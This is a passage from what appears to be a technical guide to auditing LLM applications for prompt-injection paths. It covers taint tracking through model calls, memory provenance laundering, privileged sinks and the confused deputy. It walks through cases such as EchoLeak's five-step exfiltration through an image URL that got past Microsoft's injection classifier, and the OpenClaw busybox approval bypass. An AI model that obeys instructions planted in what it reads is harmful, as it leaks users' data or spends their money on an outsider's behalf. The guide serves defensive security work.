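5  rules = "Facts you have already checked:\n" + facts
6  reply = model([system(rules), user(question)], tools=[send_email])
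```

Line 3 saves the note's text but not the page's address. On Friday the program loads the note with everything else in memory and puts it all in the system message, described as checked even though nobody checked it. The user's question may be innocent, and a taint tracker that doesn't list `load_memory` as a source will find no path to `send_email`.

*Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) distinguishes provenance loss, which removes information about where text came from, from laundering, which then makes the text appear to have a stronger role than its origin warrants. The loss happens in line 3 and the laundering in line 5. Changing line 5 to say "Notes from the web" would describe this note more accurately but would mislabel notes that came from the user. Because the program discarded the note's origin on Monday, it can't choose the right label on Friday.

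The remedy is to save the origin with the text. *Utility Under Attack* gives each memory a trust level based on the channel it arrived through, and a caller can assign a level below its own but not above it. This rule doesn't account for what the caller has read. If the assistant above counts as a trusted caller, it could still save a stranger's sentence at its own level, so the auditor needs to check that the level also reflects the contents of the prompt in line 2. *Clawed and Dangerous* (2026) sketches a fuller, signed record that links each entry to the user's request and the tool call that produced it. The signature would reveal later changes to an entry, but not an origin that was already wrong when the entry was signed.

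*Memory Provenance Laundering in LLM Agents* (2026) compares recorded origin with filters that inspect the text. In a test involving web requests, a content filter let 30 per cent of attacks through and blocked every legitimate task, while a design that used recorded origin stopped every attack and completed every legitimate task. A strict version of a design that inferred origin from the wording blocked all legitimate work, and a permissive version let 98.4 per cent of attacks succeed. The designers ran these tests themselves, but the failure of inference is consistent with Fei and colleagues' bound. With 20 per cent of origin records missing, the recorded-origin design still allowed no unauthorised action, but its success on legitimate tasks fell to 81.4 per cent.

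An auditor therefore has to follow both the writes to memory and the reads from it. If the store does not record who wrote each entry, the auditor has to apply the writer test to the store as a whole.

### Is the prompt itself a sink?

Tools differ on whether user text in a prompt counts as a finding. Psalm's *TaintedLlmPrompt* rule reports one whenever user input can reach a prompt. In the documentation's example, a question from a web request goes to a method that stands in for a real model call and always returns an empty string. The example shows that the rule applies regardless of what happens to the reply.

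One argument for ending the analysis at the prompt is that the flaw lies in how the program builds it. The Common Weakness Enumeration, a catalogue of types of software flaw, classifies the problem this way. Its entry *Improper Neutralization of Input Used for LLM Prompting* (GCVE) describes prompts constructed so that the model fails to distinguish user input from the developer's directives. Ending at the prompt is also practical, because the reply may go to a service whose code is not scanned, and some harms, such as false advice to a customer, involve no dangerous function. It also doesn't require information about how the model uses its input.

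Nearly every chatbot puts the user's question in a prompt, so a tool that reports every prompt gives the same warning for a bot that can only discuss shoes and for an agent that can run shell commands. Reporting every prompt also doesn't guarantee that the tool catches every source. Psalm's default list of sources covers web requests, uploaded file names and network reads, but not database reads, so it would miss a stored note unless the team added that source.

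GitHub's query for system prompts and tool descriptions is narrower, and GitHub rates its precision as high. In the shop assistant, it could report a shop name that came from a web request. It would not report the help pages or the customer's question, which are in a user message, although either could lead the model to call `refund`.

Other tools check what the reply can do. Snyk, a security company, follows the fresh-source convention and reports when model output reaches a sensitive function. This focuses attention on replies that can cause harm and shows the developer which operation to restrict. But a general scanner is unlikely to classify a shop's own `refund` function as sensitive, and it may miss the call if a framework selects the function by name at run time. Snyk's rule also produces the same false alarms as the fresh-source convention.

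Deepclause's analyser rates tainted data as critical in a code-execution call, high in a system prompt, and medium in the conversation history that a task inherits. These ratings depend more on where the text arrives than on what the agent is authorised to do. For example, a tainted system prompt in an agent with no tools would rank above tainted conversation history in an agent that can pay refunds.

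For an audit, the prompt is an intermediate step on the path, because adding text to it has no effect outside the model. A prompt warning still helps by identifying the first half of a possible path. Several products report the two halves separately. AWS's *October 2025 change log* (2025) lists one Python rule for prompt injection and another for unsafe handling of model output. The release notes *packagist psalm/plugin-laravel v4.16.0* describe a Psalm plugin that checks for both problems in applications built with the Laravel framework.

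The auditor has to join the prompt half of the path to the output half at the same model call and check that the sink is privileged. If the prompt half is present but the reply's destination is unknown, the path is unresolved and can't be closed yet. The Laravel plugin has a setting that turns off prompt warnings but keeps output warnings. A team that uses it will see fewer alerts but lose the half of the path that identifies the outsider.

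## Whether influence passes through the model

An auditor who joins the two halves of a path at a model call assumes that text in the prompt can change the reply. Some placeholders appear not to affect the reply. If the auditor could prove this about a placeholder, that would close every path through it.

### The call as a function

In the notation o = M(T[p₁, …, pₙ]), the question is which of the placeholders p₁ to pₙ reach the output o. Take a bot that restarts services on request:

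```
1  service = choose(["web", "mail"], form["service"])
2  name    = form["display_name"]
3  reply   = model("Write a command that restarts the " + service +
                   " service. Requested by " + name)
4  run_shell(reply)
```

The code limits p₁, the service, to two words. The requester can set p₂, the display name, to anything. If the name is Ana, the reply is probably a restart command that doesn't contain "Ana".

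An analyser can taint everything in line 3 and report a path from the display name to the shell, or taint nothing and end the path at the model. It can also estimate which placeholders the reply uses and pass on only their taint marks.

The third option depends on what "uses" means. One can look at a single recorded call and check whether its output reflects the name Ana. An audit has to consider every name that the requester could have entered. Let X be the set of those names and H the set of replies that would do harm at the sink. The audit is concerned with

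max over x ∈ X of Pr[ M(T[service, x]) ∈ H ],

whereas the recorded call gives information about one x. For Ana the probability is close to zero. For a display name worded as an instruction it may be close to one. Trying more names can reveal a higher maximum, but no number of harmless replies puts a ceiling on it.

### Label creep

Marking everything as tainted is the only option that can't miss a flow through the model. According to *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), it is also the only safe assumption currently available when a prompt combines data from several sources. The drawback is label creep, in which marks spread with each operation until almost everything carries one and they no longer help distinguish risky data from the rest.

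*An Empirical Study of Information Flows in Real-World JavaScript* (2019) measured label creep in ordinary programs, without language models, and found that it grew steadily in most of them as they ran. Plain taint tracking produced 45.4 per cent less label creep than a stricter method that also followed some implicit flows. In one program, the stricter method would have reported a flow into a code-execution function, although an attacker could control only whether the function was called, not what code it executed.

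Agents make the problem worse because each reply goes into the next prompt. If an agent reads a stranger's web page in the second of twenty steps, every later reply is tainted, along with every tool call that follows from one. Gregory, Domico and colleagues (2026), in *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, simulated this spread without running a language model. They generated 1,000 tasks of 20 tool calls each, divided the calls among five agents, and counted the calls that introduced a sensitive label or ran under one. Labels spread less in groups of agents with more direct links (a correlation of −0.96), because labelled data passed through fewer intermediaries. With four sensitive calls, routing all messages through a central agent raised the share of calls counted by about five percentage points compared with direct communication. Concentrating the sensitive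 tools in a few agents also reduced the spread.

No arrangement prevented label creep, so Gregory and colleagues argue for declassification, a controlled step that lowers a label. Their labels mark sensitive data, but labels for untrusted data combine by the same rule.

### PRISM's labels

PRISM, the system that Xu and colleagues built for their study of model calls, takes the third option. It compares each placeholder's value with the output and classifies what happened to it. The first dimension of the classification is how much of the value survives:

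| Level | What survives | Example |
|---|---|---|
| L4 | The words | A search phrase reappears in the answer |
| L3 | The meaning | "Fix the login bug" comes back in other words |
| L2 | The main points | A 500-word document becomes two sentences |
| L1 | A signal | A product review becomes a score of 4 |
| L0 | Nothing visible | A system prompt leaves no trace |

The second dimension is the form of the output, which can be natural language, a structured format such as JSON, or something executable such as code or a shell command. The form matters because a sentence that describes a command does nothing until code runs it.

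Two of the researchers derived 15 labels from these dimensions. After reviewing 200 randomly chosen pairs of placeholder and output they added ten more, and a second review produced no others. The 25 labels fall into eight groups:

| Group | Labels | Level |
|---|---|---|
| Verbatim | Fragment Copy, Template Slotting, Keyword Echo | L4 |
| Rewrite | Paraphrase Rewrite, Persona Rewriting, Translation, Standalone Question Rewrite | L3 |
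| Compression | General Summarization, Evidence-Constrained Summary | L2 |
| Format | JSON-Only Template, Non-JSON Template, Behavioral Constraint | L1–L4 |
| Decision | Binary Decision, Computed Number, Category Label, Ranking | L1 |
| Generation | Content Expansion, Code Snippet, CLI Commands | L1–L4 |
| Gating | Missing Context, Missing Capabilities, Policy Refusal | L0 |
| Weak or none | Mostly Common Knowledge, Ignored, Unclassifiable | L0 |

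A placeholder can have several labels. Write L(p) for the set of labels that p receives at one call, and let N be the non-reachable set:

N = {Ignored, Missing Context, Missing Capabilities, Policy Refusal}.

A placeholder is reachable if at least one of its labels lies outside N:

reach(p) ⇔ L(p) ⊈ N.

The output is tainted if at least one placeholder is both reachable and tainted:

tainted(o) ⇔ reach(pᵢ) and tainted(pᵢ) for some i.

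The label Mostly Common Knowledge stays outside N because the placeholder may still have determined the topic, and Unclassifiable stays outside as a precaution. In the restart bot, the name Ana would receive only the label Ignored, so PRISM would treat the reply as clean and report no path from the display name to the shell.

Xu and colleagues describe PRISM as sound relative to its labelling, meaning that if the labels never place a reachable placeholder wholly inside N, the summary never marks one as unreachable. The guarantee depends entirely on that condition, which they concede nobody can prove for a model whose workings are hidden.

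They therefore tested the labels on their 8,119 reconstructed pairs from open-source Python programs. Three language models from different companies labelled every pair, then saw one another's reasons and could revise their answers. A label counted if at least two of the three supported it. The models' agreement was 0.77 on Fleiss' kappa, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect. On a sample of 200 pairs that two of the researchers also labelled, agreement among all five was 0.72. These scores show good consistency, but all five raters looked at the same recorded output, so they could agree perfectly about Ana without learning anything about a hostile name. In the full set, 7 per cent of placeholders had only non-reachable labels.

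### The 353-pair test

The same team tested whether the labels improve taint analysis, using 353 placeholder-sink pairs from 62 Python files that contain dangerous operations. Three reviewers judged whether an attacker with full control of the placeholder could get text through the model to the sink. They answered yes for 110 pairs and no for 243.

PRISM first discards placeholders whose labels all lie in N. For the rest, it uses a language model to determine from the source code whether the reply reaches the sink. One rival method used a language model to judge the whole path at once, without labels.

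The published results give precision, the share of reported pairs that are real, and recall, the share of real pairs that the method reports. F1 combines the two. The counts in the last two columns follow from those figures:

| Method | Precision | Recall | F1 | Misses | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taint everything | 31.2% | 100% | 47.5% | 0 | 243 |
| One model judges the whole path (best of four) | 58.1% | 68.2% | 62.8% | 35 | 54 |
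| PRISM (best of four) | 72.5% | 93.6% | 81.7% | 7 | 39 |

In PRISM's best row, recall is 93.6 per cent of 110 real pairs, so it found 103 and missed 7. Its precision of 72.5 per cent implies about 142 reports, of which 39 were false. The paper's error analysis instead gives 17 misses and 17 false alarms, which would make precision and recall both 84.5 per cent. No row has those values, and PRISM's other three rows imply 11 to 13 misses and 35 to 43 false alarms. The figures of 7 and 39 are safer because precision, recall and F1 are consistent with each other in every row. The 17s may come from an earlier run.

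F1 weights misses and false alarms equally, which is a poor fit for a security audit. Compared with tainting everything, PRISM avoids 204 of the 243 false alarms but misses 7 paths. If one missed path is worse than about 29 false alarms, tainting everything is the better choice.

The comparison also understates how well tainting everything can work. The version tested reported every placeholder with every sink in the file, even where the reply never reached the sink. An ordinary taint tracker that marks every reply would still follow the reply through the code. Most of PRISM's improvement seems to come from this tracing. Only 26 of the 243 harmless pairs had the label Ignored, and the published breakdown omits labels with fewer than five pairs, apparently including the other three in N. If so, the labels can account for at most about 40 of the 204 avoided false alarms. An auditor can avoid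 the rest by tracing each reply to its sink, as several scanners do, without declaring any placeholder unreachable.

### Six flaws in OpenClaw

Xu and colleagues also tried PRISM on OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant that can run commands on its user's computer. They tried to reproduce every closed prompt-injection vulnerability in the project's repository on two models, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Six still worked. Xu and colleagues attribute the failure of the others to the models' safety training.

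The evaluation covered the code before and after the fix for each of the six vulnerabilities, making twelve cases. PRISM flagged all six vulnerable versions and none of the repaired ones. An analysis that tainted everything flagged all twelve, and a model judging the whole path without labels missed two vulnerabilities and raised one false alarm.

The perfect score is partly due to how the test cases were selected. A flaw qualified only if the model visibly acted on the injected text, which is nearly the same as having a label outside N. The flaws that no longer worked on those two models would have been a harder test, because the application looks safe from the model's behaviour while the code may still have an open path. Safety training is a probabilistic control, so some of these flaws might work again with a different model or different wording.

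CVE-2026-22175, one of the six, shows the difference between watching the model and reading the code. In PRISM's accompanying account, an attacker's message enters the prompt, the model turns it into a command request, and OpenClaw runs the command and reveals the computer's password file. After the patch, the model refused, so the placeholder's label changed from Content Expansion to Policy Refusal.

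NVD's *CVE-2026-22175 Detail*, the entry in the United States government's vulnerability database, instead places the flaw in how OpenClaw checked commands against those the user had permanently approved. OpenClaw didn't recognise busybox, a program that bundles many small tools, as a wrapper that can start other commands. An attacker could therefore run a different command under the same wrapper and still satisfy the stored approval. The entry gives a severity of 7.1 out of 10 and lists versions before 2026.2.23 as affected.

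The approval check runs after the model, so a corrected check would stop the command even if the model still requested it. Nothing in NVD's description suggests that the repair involved the prompt, so the refusal PRISM recorded may have had little to do with the fix, even though the resulting verdict was correct. An auditor would need to name the approval check as the control that closes the path, because the model may not refuse next time.

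### Sightline and the evidence in attention

Labelling with a language model is slow, taking roughly 13 seconds per placeholder for each labelling model. *Sightline* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2026) replaces this labelling with a measurement inside the model that takes a fifth of a second or less per call. Two of PRISM's developers worked on *Sightline*.

Most current language models are transformers, which process text as a sequence of short pieces called tokens. At each position, components called attention heads assign weights to the current and earlier positions that control how much information each one contributes. Sightline adds up the weight that the positions producing the output give to a placeholder's tokens. Its designers call this sum the reading of the placeholder, and prove that if no later position reads a placeholder, a very small change to it cannot affect the output.

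In practice the model reads every placeholder at least faintly, and a faint reading proves nothing. Their proof uses a head that divides its attention between a placeholder with value u and one fixed position. The placeholder's share is

a = 1 / (1 + e^(−βu)).

With β = 20 and u = −1, the placeholder's share of attention is about two billionths, and the reply follows the fixed position. With u = 1, the share is almost 1, and the reply switches. Anyone who measured the head only at u = −1 would conclude that the placeholder doesn't matter. The placeholder's value helps determine how much attention it receives, and in an attack the outsider chooses that value. Xu and colleagues compare the effect to Denning's implicit flow through a branch that did not run.

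High attention to a placeholder doesn't prove that it influenced the output, since an attention head can attend to a placeholder and pass nothing on. Gradient-based methods, which measure how sensitive the output is to tiny changes, give values near zero when the model is very confident, even if the placeholder decided the answer. Deletion tests, which remove the placeholder and check whether the output changes, fail when the same content appears elsewhere in the prompt.

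Sightline therefore learns from labelled calls which patterns of reading indicate real use, and gives each placeholder a score. A calibration step then sets the threshold below which it prunes, meaning that it treats the placeholder as having no influence:

1. Take n groups of related repositories and draw one true flow from each, that is, a placeholder that the output did use.
2. Choose the acceptable miss rate α and compute k = ⌊α(n + 1)⌋.
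3. Set the threshold at the k-th smallest score among the n flows.

With n = 1,000 and α = 1%, k is 10. If a new true flow comes from the same population, its score is equally likely to take any rank among the 1,001, so the chance that it falls below the threshold is at most 10/1,001, or just under 1%.

In tests on four open models, with code from 2,103 groups of repositories that were not in its training data, Sightline missed about 1 per cent of true flows. It pruned 43.9 to 65.6 per cent of the spurious flows that tainting everything would add, while the best competing method for each model pruned 22.4 to 37.7 per cent. Sightline still pruned 43.8 to 60.1 per cent when the calibration data came from a different collection of programs.

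The 1 per cent is the share of true flows that Sightline misses. Among the placeholders it prunes, the share that did reach the output is higher, roughly one in ten, because most placeholders are true flows. Only 12 to 14 per cent of those in the test did not reach the output. Out of 100 typical placeholders, about 87 reach it, and Sightline wrongly prunes about 0.9 of these. It correctly prunes 6 to 9 of the other 13. The one-in-ten figure is approximate, because the guarantee averages over calls and not over placeholders, but it is a better guide than the 1 per cent to how far an auditor can trust a single pruned placeholder.

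### When an attacker chooses the text

Both tools learned how a model handles ordinary input. PRISM's labels are based on plausible values that its agent filled in. For Sightline, a language model proposed similar values and was told not to choose values that favoured either answer. When other models proposed new values for 100 of Sightline's placeholders, the verdict stayed the same for 96 to 98 per cent of them. The estimates are therefore stable across ordinary values, but they may not hold for attackers, who have no reason to choose ordinary values.

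The 353-pair test gives a rough idea of the difference, because its labels came from plausible values while its reviewers assumed an attacker in full control. Thirty pairs were labelled Ignored because the model seemed to ignore the placeholder, but the reviewers judged that an attacker could get through in four of them (13 per cent). Some of the four may also have had other labels, in which case PRISM would still have treated them as reachable. The sample is too small to give a reliable rate.

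The other labels in N are no more durable. Missing Context means the model lacked information it needed, which an attacker may be able to supply in the same placeholder. Missing Capabilities may no longer apply after the developer adds a tool. Policy Refusal records the model's response to one wording and may not hold for another.

Sightline's guarantee has a similar limit. It requires new calls to be exchangeable with the calibration calls, which roughly means that both come from the same mixture of cases in no particular order. An attacker who chooses the input to suit an attack breaks that condition, so the 1 per cent figure no longer applies.

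Sightline's designers tested it on attacks by replaying tool calls from an agent working on AgentDojo, a public benchmark of injection attacks. With the permitted miss rate raised to 5 per cent, Sightline removed half of the label creep. Combined with a rule that blocks any consequential call carrying an untrusted label, it stopped all 34 attack calls. However, the designers calibrated it on other episodes from the same experiment, so the attacks resembled the calibration data, and the benchmark's injections weren't written to lower Sightline's scores. The result is also consistent with a true failure rate of up to about 8 per cent, because there were only 34 attack calls.

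The AgentDojo test also gave Sightline an advantage that an auditor lacks, because a monitor in a running system examines the call that contains the attack. Before release, an auditor has only test conversations with harmless inputs, such as the name Ana.

The developers of these tools don't claim more than this. Xu and colleagues write that when PRISM excludes a placeholder, it is reporting that it found no influence, not that anything has made the value safe. Xu and colleagues state that Sightline summarises one recorded call at a time and that its bound is an average over calls. Štorek, Holzer and colleagues (2026), in *GIF*, measure how far the model's output shifts when they slightly disturb the internal representation of a stretch of the prompt. In their example, an instruction hidden in a job applicant's CV contributes 82 bits to a hiring recommendation, compared with 27 from the employer's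 criteria. A computer has checked their proof that the measure does not understate the flow, but the proof covers only small disturbances. They say they do not examine how the model behaves under arbitrary changes to the prompt, which an auditor needs to know.

A placeholder that the model ignored in ordinary use therefore still counts as reachable in an audit. To rule out that link, the auditor needs a fact about the program, for example that the placeholder never enters the prompt or that the code restricts it to harmless values, as it restricts `service` in line 1.

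The estimates can still help an auditor confirm that influence passes through the model, as when a recorded call shows that a placeholder shaped a command. The estimates can also help the auditor decide what to examine first. In the 353-pair test, the reviewers found a path to the sink for 87.5 per cent of pairs labelled CLI Commands and 85.2 per cent of those labelled Code Snippet, compared with 11.1 per cent of those labelled Paraphrase Rewrite.

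### Running the model again without the untrusted text

Researchers at Microsoft and two academic institutions found a way to reduce label creep that relies less on the estimate. Siddiqui, Gaonkar and colleagues (2024), in *Permissive Information-Flow Analysis for Large Language Models*, start with a prompt x and a set of documents C, each with a label such as trusted or untrusted. Their method has four steps:

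1. Run the model on x and all of C to get a reply y.
2. For a milder label, such as trusted, keep only the documents that qualify for it. Call this subset S.
3. Check whether y remains almost as likely when the model has only S. If U measures how well the model predicts y, the condition is U(y | x, C) − U(y | x, S) ≤ λ, where λ is a tolerance that the developer sets.
4. If the condition holds, run the model again on x and S, and return the new reply with the milder label. Otherwise return a reply with the stricter label.

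Step 3 is an estimate, like PRISM's or Sightline's, and can be wrong. But if the check passes, the program replaces the reply that the estimate was about with one that the model wrote without the untrusted documents, so their text cannot have shaped its wording. An outsider can at most affect which of the two replies the program returns, for instance by making y so unusual that the check fails, in which case the reply keeps its untrusted label.

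Across three sets of test data, the method found exactly the right label in at least 75 per cent of cases, and in at least half it found a milder label than tainting everything would have given. In conversations with an agent, it assigned a milder label in more than 85 per cent of cases than a baseline that relied on the model's introspection. The method assumes that the documents' labels are correct, so if a customer's note is wrongly marked as trusted, the second run includes it. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (2025) presents a run-time design that gives each reply the labels of everything in its prompt, and notes that the design could accommodate this method.

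An auditor can check such a design by verifying in the code that the second prompt contains nothing an outsider wrote, that the reply from the first run never reaches the sink under the milder label, and that the labels pass the writer test. Memory and conversation history need the same check.

The restart bot has a simpler fix. If the command doesn't depend on who asked for it, the developer can delete the display name from the prompt. This closes the path from the name to the shell, whatever name a user enters.

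## Privileged sinks

If an outsider's text can shape a model's reply, the possible damage depends on what the program does with that reply. The auditor lists every operation that a reply can trigger or supply with data, then identifies those that would let the outsider do something they otherwise couldn't.

### Privilege depends on the writer

A sink is privileged for a source if it can do something that the source's least trusted writer could not do directly. Let D(w) be everything that the writer w could do without the application, and D(k) everything that the sink k could do with any arguments the model might supply. Then k is privileged for w when

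D(k) ⊄ D(w).

Customers of the online shop can already look up their own orders on the website, so a `find_order` tool that returns only those orders is not privileged for the customer. If the tool accepts any order number, it is privileged, because it can reveal a stranger's address. The restricted version is still privileged for an outside contractor who edits the help pages and has no right to see customers' orders, although the contractor gains little unless the application also sends the data somewhere the contractor can read it.

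A sink's privilege also depends on the identity it acts under. For example, only the company can send email from its support address, and customers are more likely to believe those emails than ones from other senders.

Under the standard in NCC Group's *Analyzing Secure AI Design Principles*, a model that reads a public forum should have only functions that forum users could themselves call. The standard applies to whole models and resembles NVIDIA's lowest-privilege rule.

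### The confused deputy

This kind of failure is called a confused deputy, after Hardy's 1988 paper *The Confused Deputy*. Hardy tells a slightly altered true story from Tymshare, a company that sold time on its computers. Tymshare kept a compiler in a directory called SYSX and gave it permission to write files there so that it could record usage statistics. Users could also name a file to receive the compiler's debugging output. One user named the company's billing file, which was also in SYSX. The operating system allowed the write because the compiler had permission to write in that directory, and the compiler overwrote the billing records.

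Hardy considered several repairs and found none adequate. The compiler could not refuse to write in SYSX, because some users might have good reason to put output there. A list of forbidden files would need updating whenever someone added a sensitive one. The code that wrote the debugging output was correct until Tymshare gave the compiler its extra permission. An auditor should expect the same problem with tools, because a new permission on a service account can create a privileged sink without any change to the tool's code.

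According to Hardy, the problem was that the compiler had authority from two sources, its user and its own permission, and no way to state which it was using. He preferred capabilities, which are references that both identify a file and authorise access to it. The user would then have had to give the compiler a capability for the billing file, which the user did not have. Rajani, Garg and Rezk, in *On access control, capabilities, their equivalence, and confused deputy attacks*, later formally defined freedom from such attacks and related it to information-flow integrity, the property that taint tracking is meant to protect.

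The shop's refund tool has the same structure as the compiler:

```
1  def refund(order_id, amount):
2      payments.send(key=SHOP_KEY, order=order_id, amount=amount)
```

The model supplies the order number and the amount, and a customer's message may have influenced both. The program supplies `SHOP_KEY`, which works for every order in the shop. The payment service checks the key, finds it valid and pays.

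Running a tool under the user's own login helps in some cases. In an example from *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (2026), an employee without access to the personnel database asks an agent for everyone's salaries, and the agent fetches them with its administrative rights. If the agent had used the employee's login, the database would have denied the request. The paper defines a confused deputy by this mismatch, where the agent has a permission that the user lacks.

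That definition does not fit an attack by someone other than the user. In an example from *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026), a user asks an agent to summarise the invoices in an inbox, and one email contains text requesting a payment. The agent forwards the request to a finance agent without the restriction that the task was read-only. The payment tool receives a valid credential and pays. The user may well have the right to make payments, so comparing the agent's authority with the user's reveals nothing wrong, but the email's sender plainly has no such right. In Hardy's story it was unclear which master the compiler was serving, whereas according to *Silent Egress* (2026), the uncertainty with an agent is about what its master intended. An audit therefore has to compare the sink's authority with that of whoever wrote the text, even when the tool uses the user's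 login.

### Classes of sink

| Class | Example | What an outsider may gain |
|---|---|---|
| Code and command execution | LangChain's calculator runs the code in the reply | The permissions of the server process |
| Database queries | A reporting assistant runs a query that the model wrote | Every table the service account can read or change |
| File access | A coding agent saves text under a file name that the model chose | Control of other files on the machine |
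| Network requests | A converter fetches any web address it receives | Pages that only the server can reach |
| Messages to people | An inbox assistant sends replies | The owner's name and contacts |
| Payments | A shopping assistant places orders | The user's money |
| Writes to memory or configuration | An assistant saves a note for later | Influence over later prompts |
| Output rendered in a browser | A chat window loads an image in the reply | A request that can carry data out |

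The network example comes from Markdownify, an MCP server that converts web pages to formatted text. Shi and colleagues found that its tool checked only that the address was not empty, so a prompt could make it fetch pages from the server's own machine (CVE-2025-5276). Outsiders can already fetch public pages, so the tool's only privilege was its access to private addresses.

Brauchler's payment example is an application in which the same model looks up the weather and makes purchases. The weather service's reply includes an instruction to order a hundred copies of a book. The user asked only about the weather, but the purchase function is available to the model when the reply arrives.

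A write to memory belongs on the list even if it does no immediate harm, because the stored text may appear in a later prompt. Conversation history counts too. In one of NCC Group's examples, a malicious product review makes a model include an instruction in its summary, and the summary then stays in the history.

Code execution dominates the published findings. He and colleagues scanned 4,772 open-source repositories for 236 sink functions and reported 101 paths:

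| Sink | Reported paths |
|---|---|
| Code or commands | 74 |
| Files | 15 |
| Network requests | 9 |
| Email | 2 |
| Database queries | 1 |

None of the 101 is a payment, a memory write or a rendered reply. This is weak evidence of how common those sinks are, since a scanner reports only the sinks on its list.

A list of dangerous library functions works particularly badly for agents. Of the MCP tools that Shi and colleagues collected, 5 per cent run terminal commands and 7.1 per cent access databases, while 44.4 per cent operate some platform. A platform tool may end in an ordinary web request to the platform's API, and a scanner that detects the request still cannot distinguish posting a comment from deleting a project. *Beyond Predefined Sinks* (2026) adds that two parameters can reach the same low-level function and still differ in risk, because a tool exposes only one of them to the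 model.

It is safer to start from the tools the program offers the model and work inwards to what each one does. *Beyond Predefined Sinks* lists several places in frameworks where tools are hidden, including plugins, functions registered at run time, and handoffs between agents. The auditor then adds everything else the program does with the model's replies, such as saving or displaying them.

### Arguments, tool choice and whether a call happens

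An outsider can influence a sink in three ways, and this program for handling support tickets allows all of them:

```
1  ticket = read_ticket()
2  reply  = model(ticket, tools=[close_ticket, refund])
3  run(reply.tool, reply.arguments)
4  urgent = model("Is this urgent? Answer yes or no: " + ticket)
5  if urgent == "yes":
6      phone_engineer("Check the ticket queue")
```

The customer who wrote the ticket may influence an argument, such as the refund amount. They may also influence which tool the program calls, so that it issues a refund instead of closing the ticket. In line 6, the message and function are both fixed, but the ticket can still determine whether the program alerts an engineer by phone.

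Ordinary data-flow tools are best at detecting influence over an argument, because they can follow the value as the program copies it from the reply to the sink. The model's choice of tool is harder to trace, because line 3 does not mention `refund` and an analyser has to work out which functions `reply.tool` could name. Many frameworks select the function internally, in which case the application's own code has no equivalent of line 3.

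Influence over whether a call happens is the hardest to detect. `phone_engineer` receives only a constant, so plain taint tracking reports nothing. The influence passes through the condition in line 5, which makes it an implicit flow in Denning's sense. An analyser could follow conditions as well as copies, but this would increase label creep.

The model can also obscure this kind of influence within a single call. *Silent Egress* describes web content that does not specify a network request but still leads an agent to make one. The attacker does not need to know the tool's name or parameters, because the model fills them in.

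*Ghost in the Agent* (2026) presents a run-time check for sink calls whose arguments contain no tainted text but that have a tainted source earlier in the chain leading to them. Before the sink runs, the check replaces that source's result with a neutral one, such as a message that the search found nothing, to test whether the agent's decision depended on it. The test gives evidence about only that call and that text. Before release, an auditor can instead assume that an outsider controls the decision, then consider the harm if the call happened at the worst moment or a thousand times in a row.

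The outsider may also gain from a call the model doesn't make. If a model decides whether to report a suspicious payment to the fraud team, the person making the payment wants it not to. No tainted value reaches the reporting function because it never runs, so the auditor has to record the harm of a missing call separately.

### Theft of data needs three conditions

Some harms need only one privileged sink, but data theft usually needs a combination of conditions. Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, names three: the agent has access to private data, it reads untrusted content through which an outsider can give it instructions, and it can communicate externally in a way that could carry the data away. Removing any one of these conditions prevents this kind of theft.

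Willison counts almost any web request as a way for data to leave, including one that loads an image, and he also counts a link the user can click. A single tool can meet all three conditions. GitHub's official MCP server could read public issues written by strangers, read private repositories, and create pull requests that exposed what it had read.

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) turns the idea into a design rule. Within one session, an agent should have at most two of these properties:

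- It processes untrustworthy inputs.
- It has access to sensitive systems or private data.
- It changes state or communicates externally.

An agent that needs all three should act only under supervision, such as a person's approval. Meta illustrates this with Email-Bot, an imaginary assistant that reads its owner's inbox and sends replies. The developer could admit only emails from trusted senders, remove the bot's access to private data, or restrict sending to trusted recipients and drafts that a person has checked.

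Meta's version covers more than theft because its third property includes changing state. Brauchler's book order falls outside Willison's rule because it sends no private data. But it does combine an untrusted reply with a sensitive account and a purchase.

In an audit, both rules are better for finding paths than for deciding whether an application is safe. An agent may have all three properties without any path that combines them, for instance if separate model calls handle the web pages and the private files and never share text. Meta's rule can also miss a path, because it counts properties within a session, and stored memory can carry a stranger's text from a session that reads the web into a later one that reads the company's files.

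Meta also allows an agent to change configuration during a session. It may browse the web first and gain access to internal systems later if it permanently loses the ability to communicate. Any malicious text is still in the prompt then, so the design depends on blocking every channel that could carry data out, including images in the reply. Meta warns that the rule does not prevent lesser harms such as misinformation in an answer, and that a user may approve a request without reading it.

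### EchoLeak, CVE-2025-32711

Microsoft 365 Copilot answers employees' questions using their emails, files and chats. In January 2025 Aim Labs, a security research team, privately reported a flaw in it that became known as EchoLeak. The public notice, reproduced in INCIBE's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025), describes a command injection that allowed an unauthorised attacker to disclose information over a network. Reddy and Gujral (2025), in *EchoLeak*, reconstruct the path:

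1. An outsider sends an email to an employee.
2. The employee later asks Copilot a question, and Copilot retrieves the email along with internal material.
3. Following the email's text, the model writes an answer containing an image whose web address includes private data.
4. The employee's chat window displays the answer and automatically requests the image.
5. The request carries the data to the outsider's server.

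The sink in Copilot was the chat window, where it showed answers to the employee who asked for them. To display an image in an answer, the browser first had to request it, and the address alone could carry data to an outsider without the employee clicking anything. An auditor who looked only for messaging tools would have missed this route because Copilot could not send emails.

Copilot could read whatever the employee could, including files the sender had no access to. *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability* (Ravia, 2025) compares the model to a "suid binary", a Unix program that runs with its owner's permissions no matter who starts it. Hardy's compiler similarly had permissions that its users lacked.

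Microsoft had a classifier for injected text, a filter for outside links and a browser rule limiting where images could come from. The attack got past all of them. Its last step used a Microsoft service that the browser rule allowed and that would fetch outside addresses on request. An auditor who finds a list of permitted addresses therefore has to check what the services at those addresses can do.

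Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers in May 2025 and published the notice on 11 June. It reported no known attacks on customers. Microsoft rated the flaw's severity 9.3 out of 10, while NVD rated it 7.5, according to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026).

Willison lists data thefts similar to EchoLeak that researchers had demonstrated in more than a dozen products since April 2023, and says that the vendors usually responded by blocking the route through which the data left. In June 2026 Microsoft announced another flaw in M365 Copilot, the product affected by EchoLeak, that could disclose information to an unauthorised attacker (*M365 Copilot Information Disclosure Vulnerability*, 2026).

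### What to record for each sink

Five attributes describe a sink well enough for the auditor to judge it later, when two identical operations may turn out to deserve different verdicts. The table applies them to the shop's refund tool and to Copilot's chat window before the fix:
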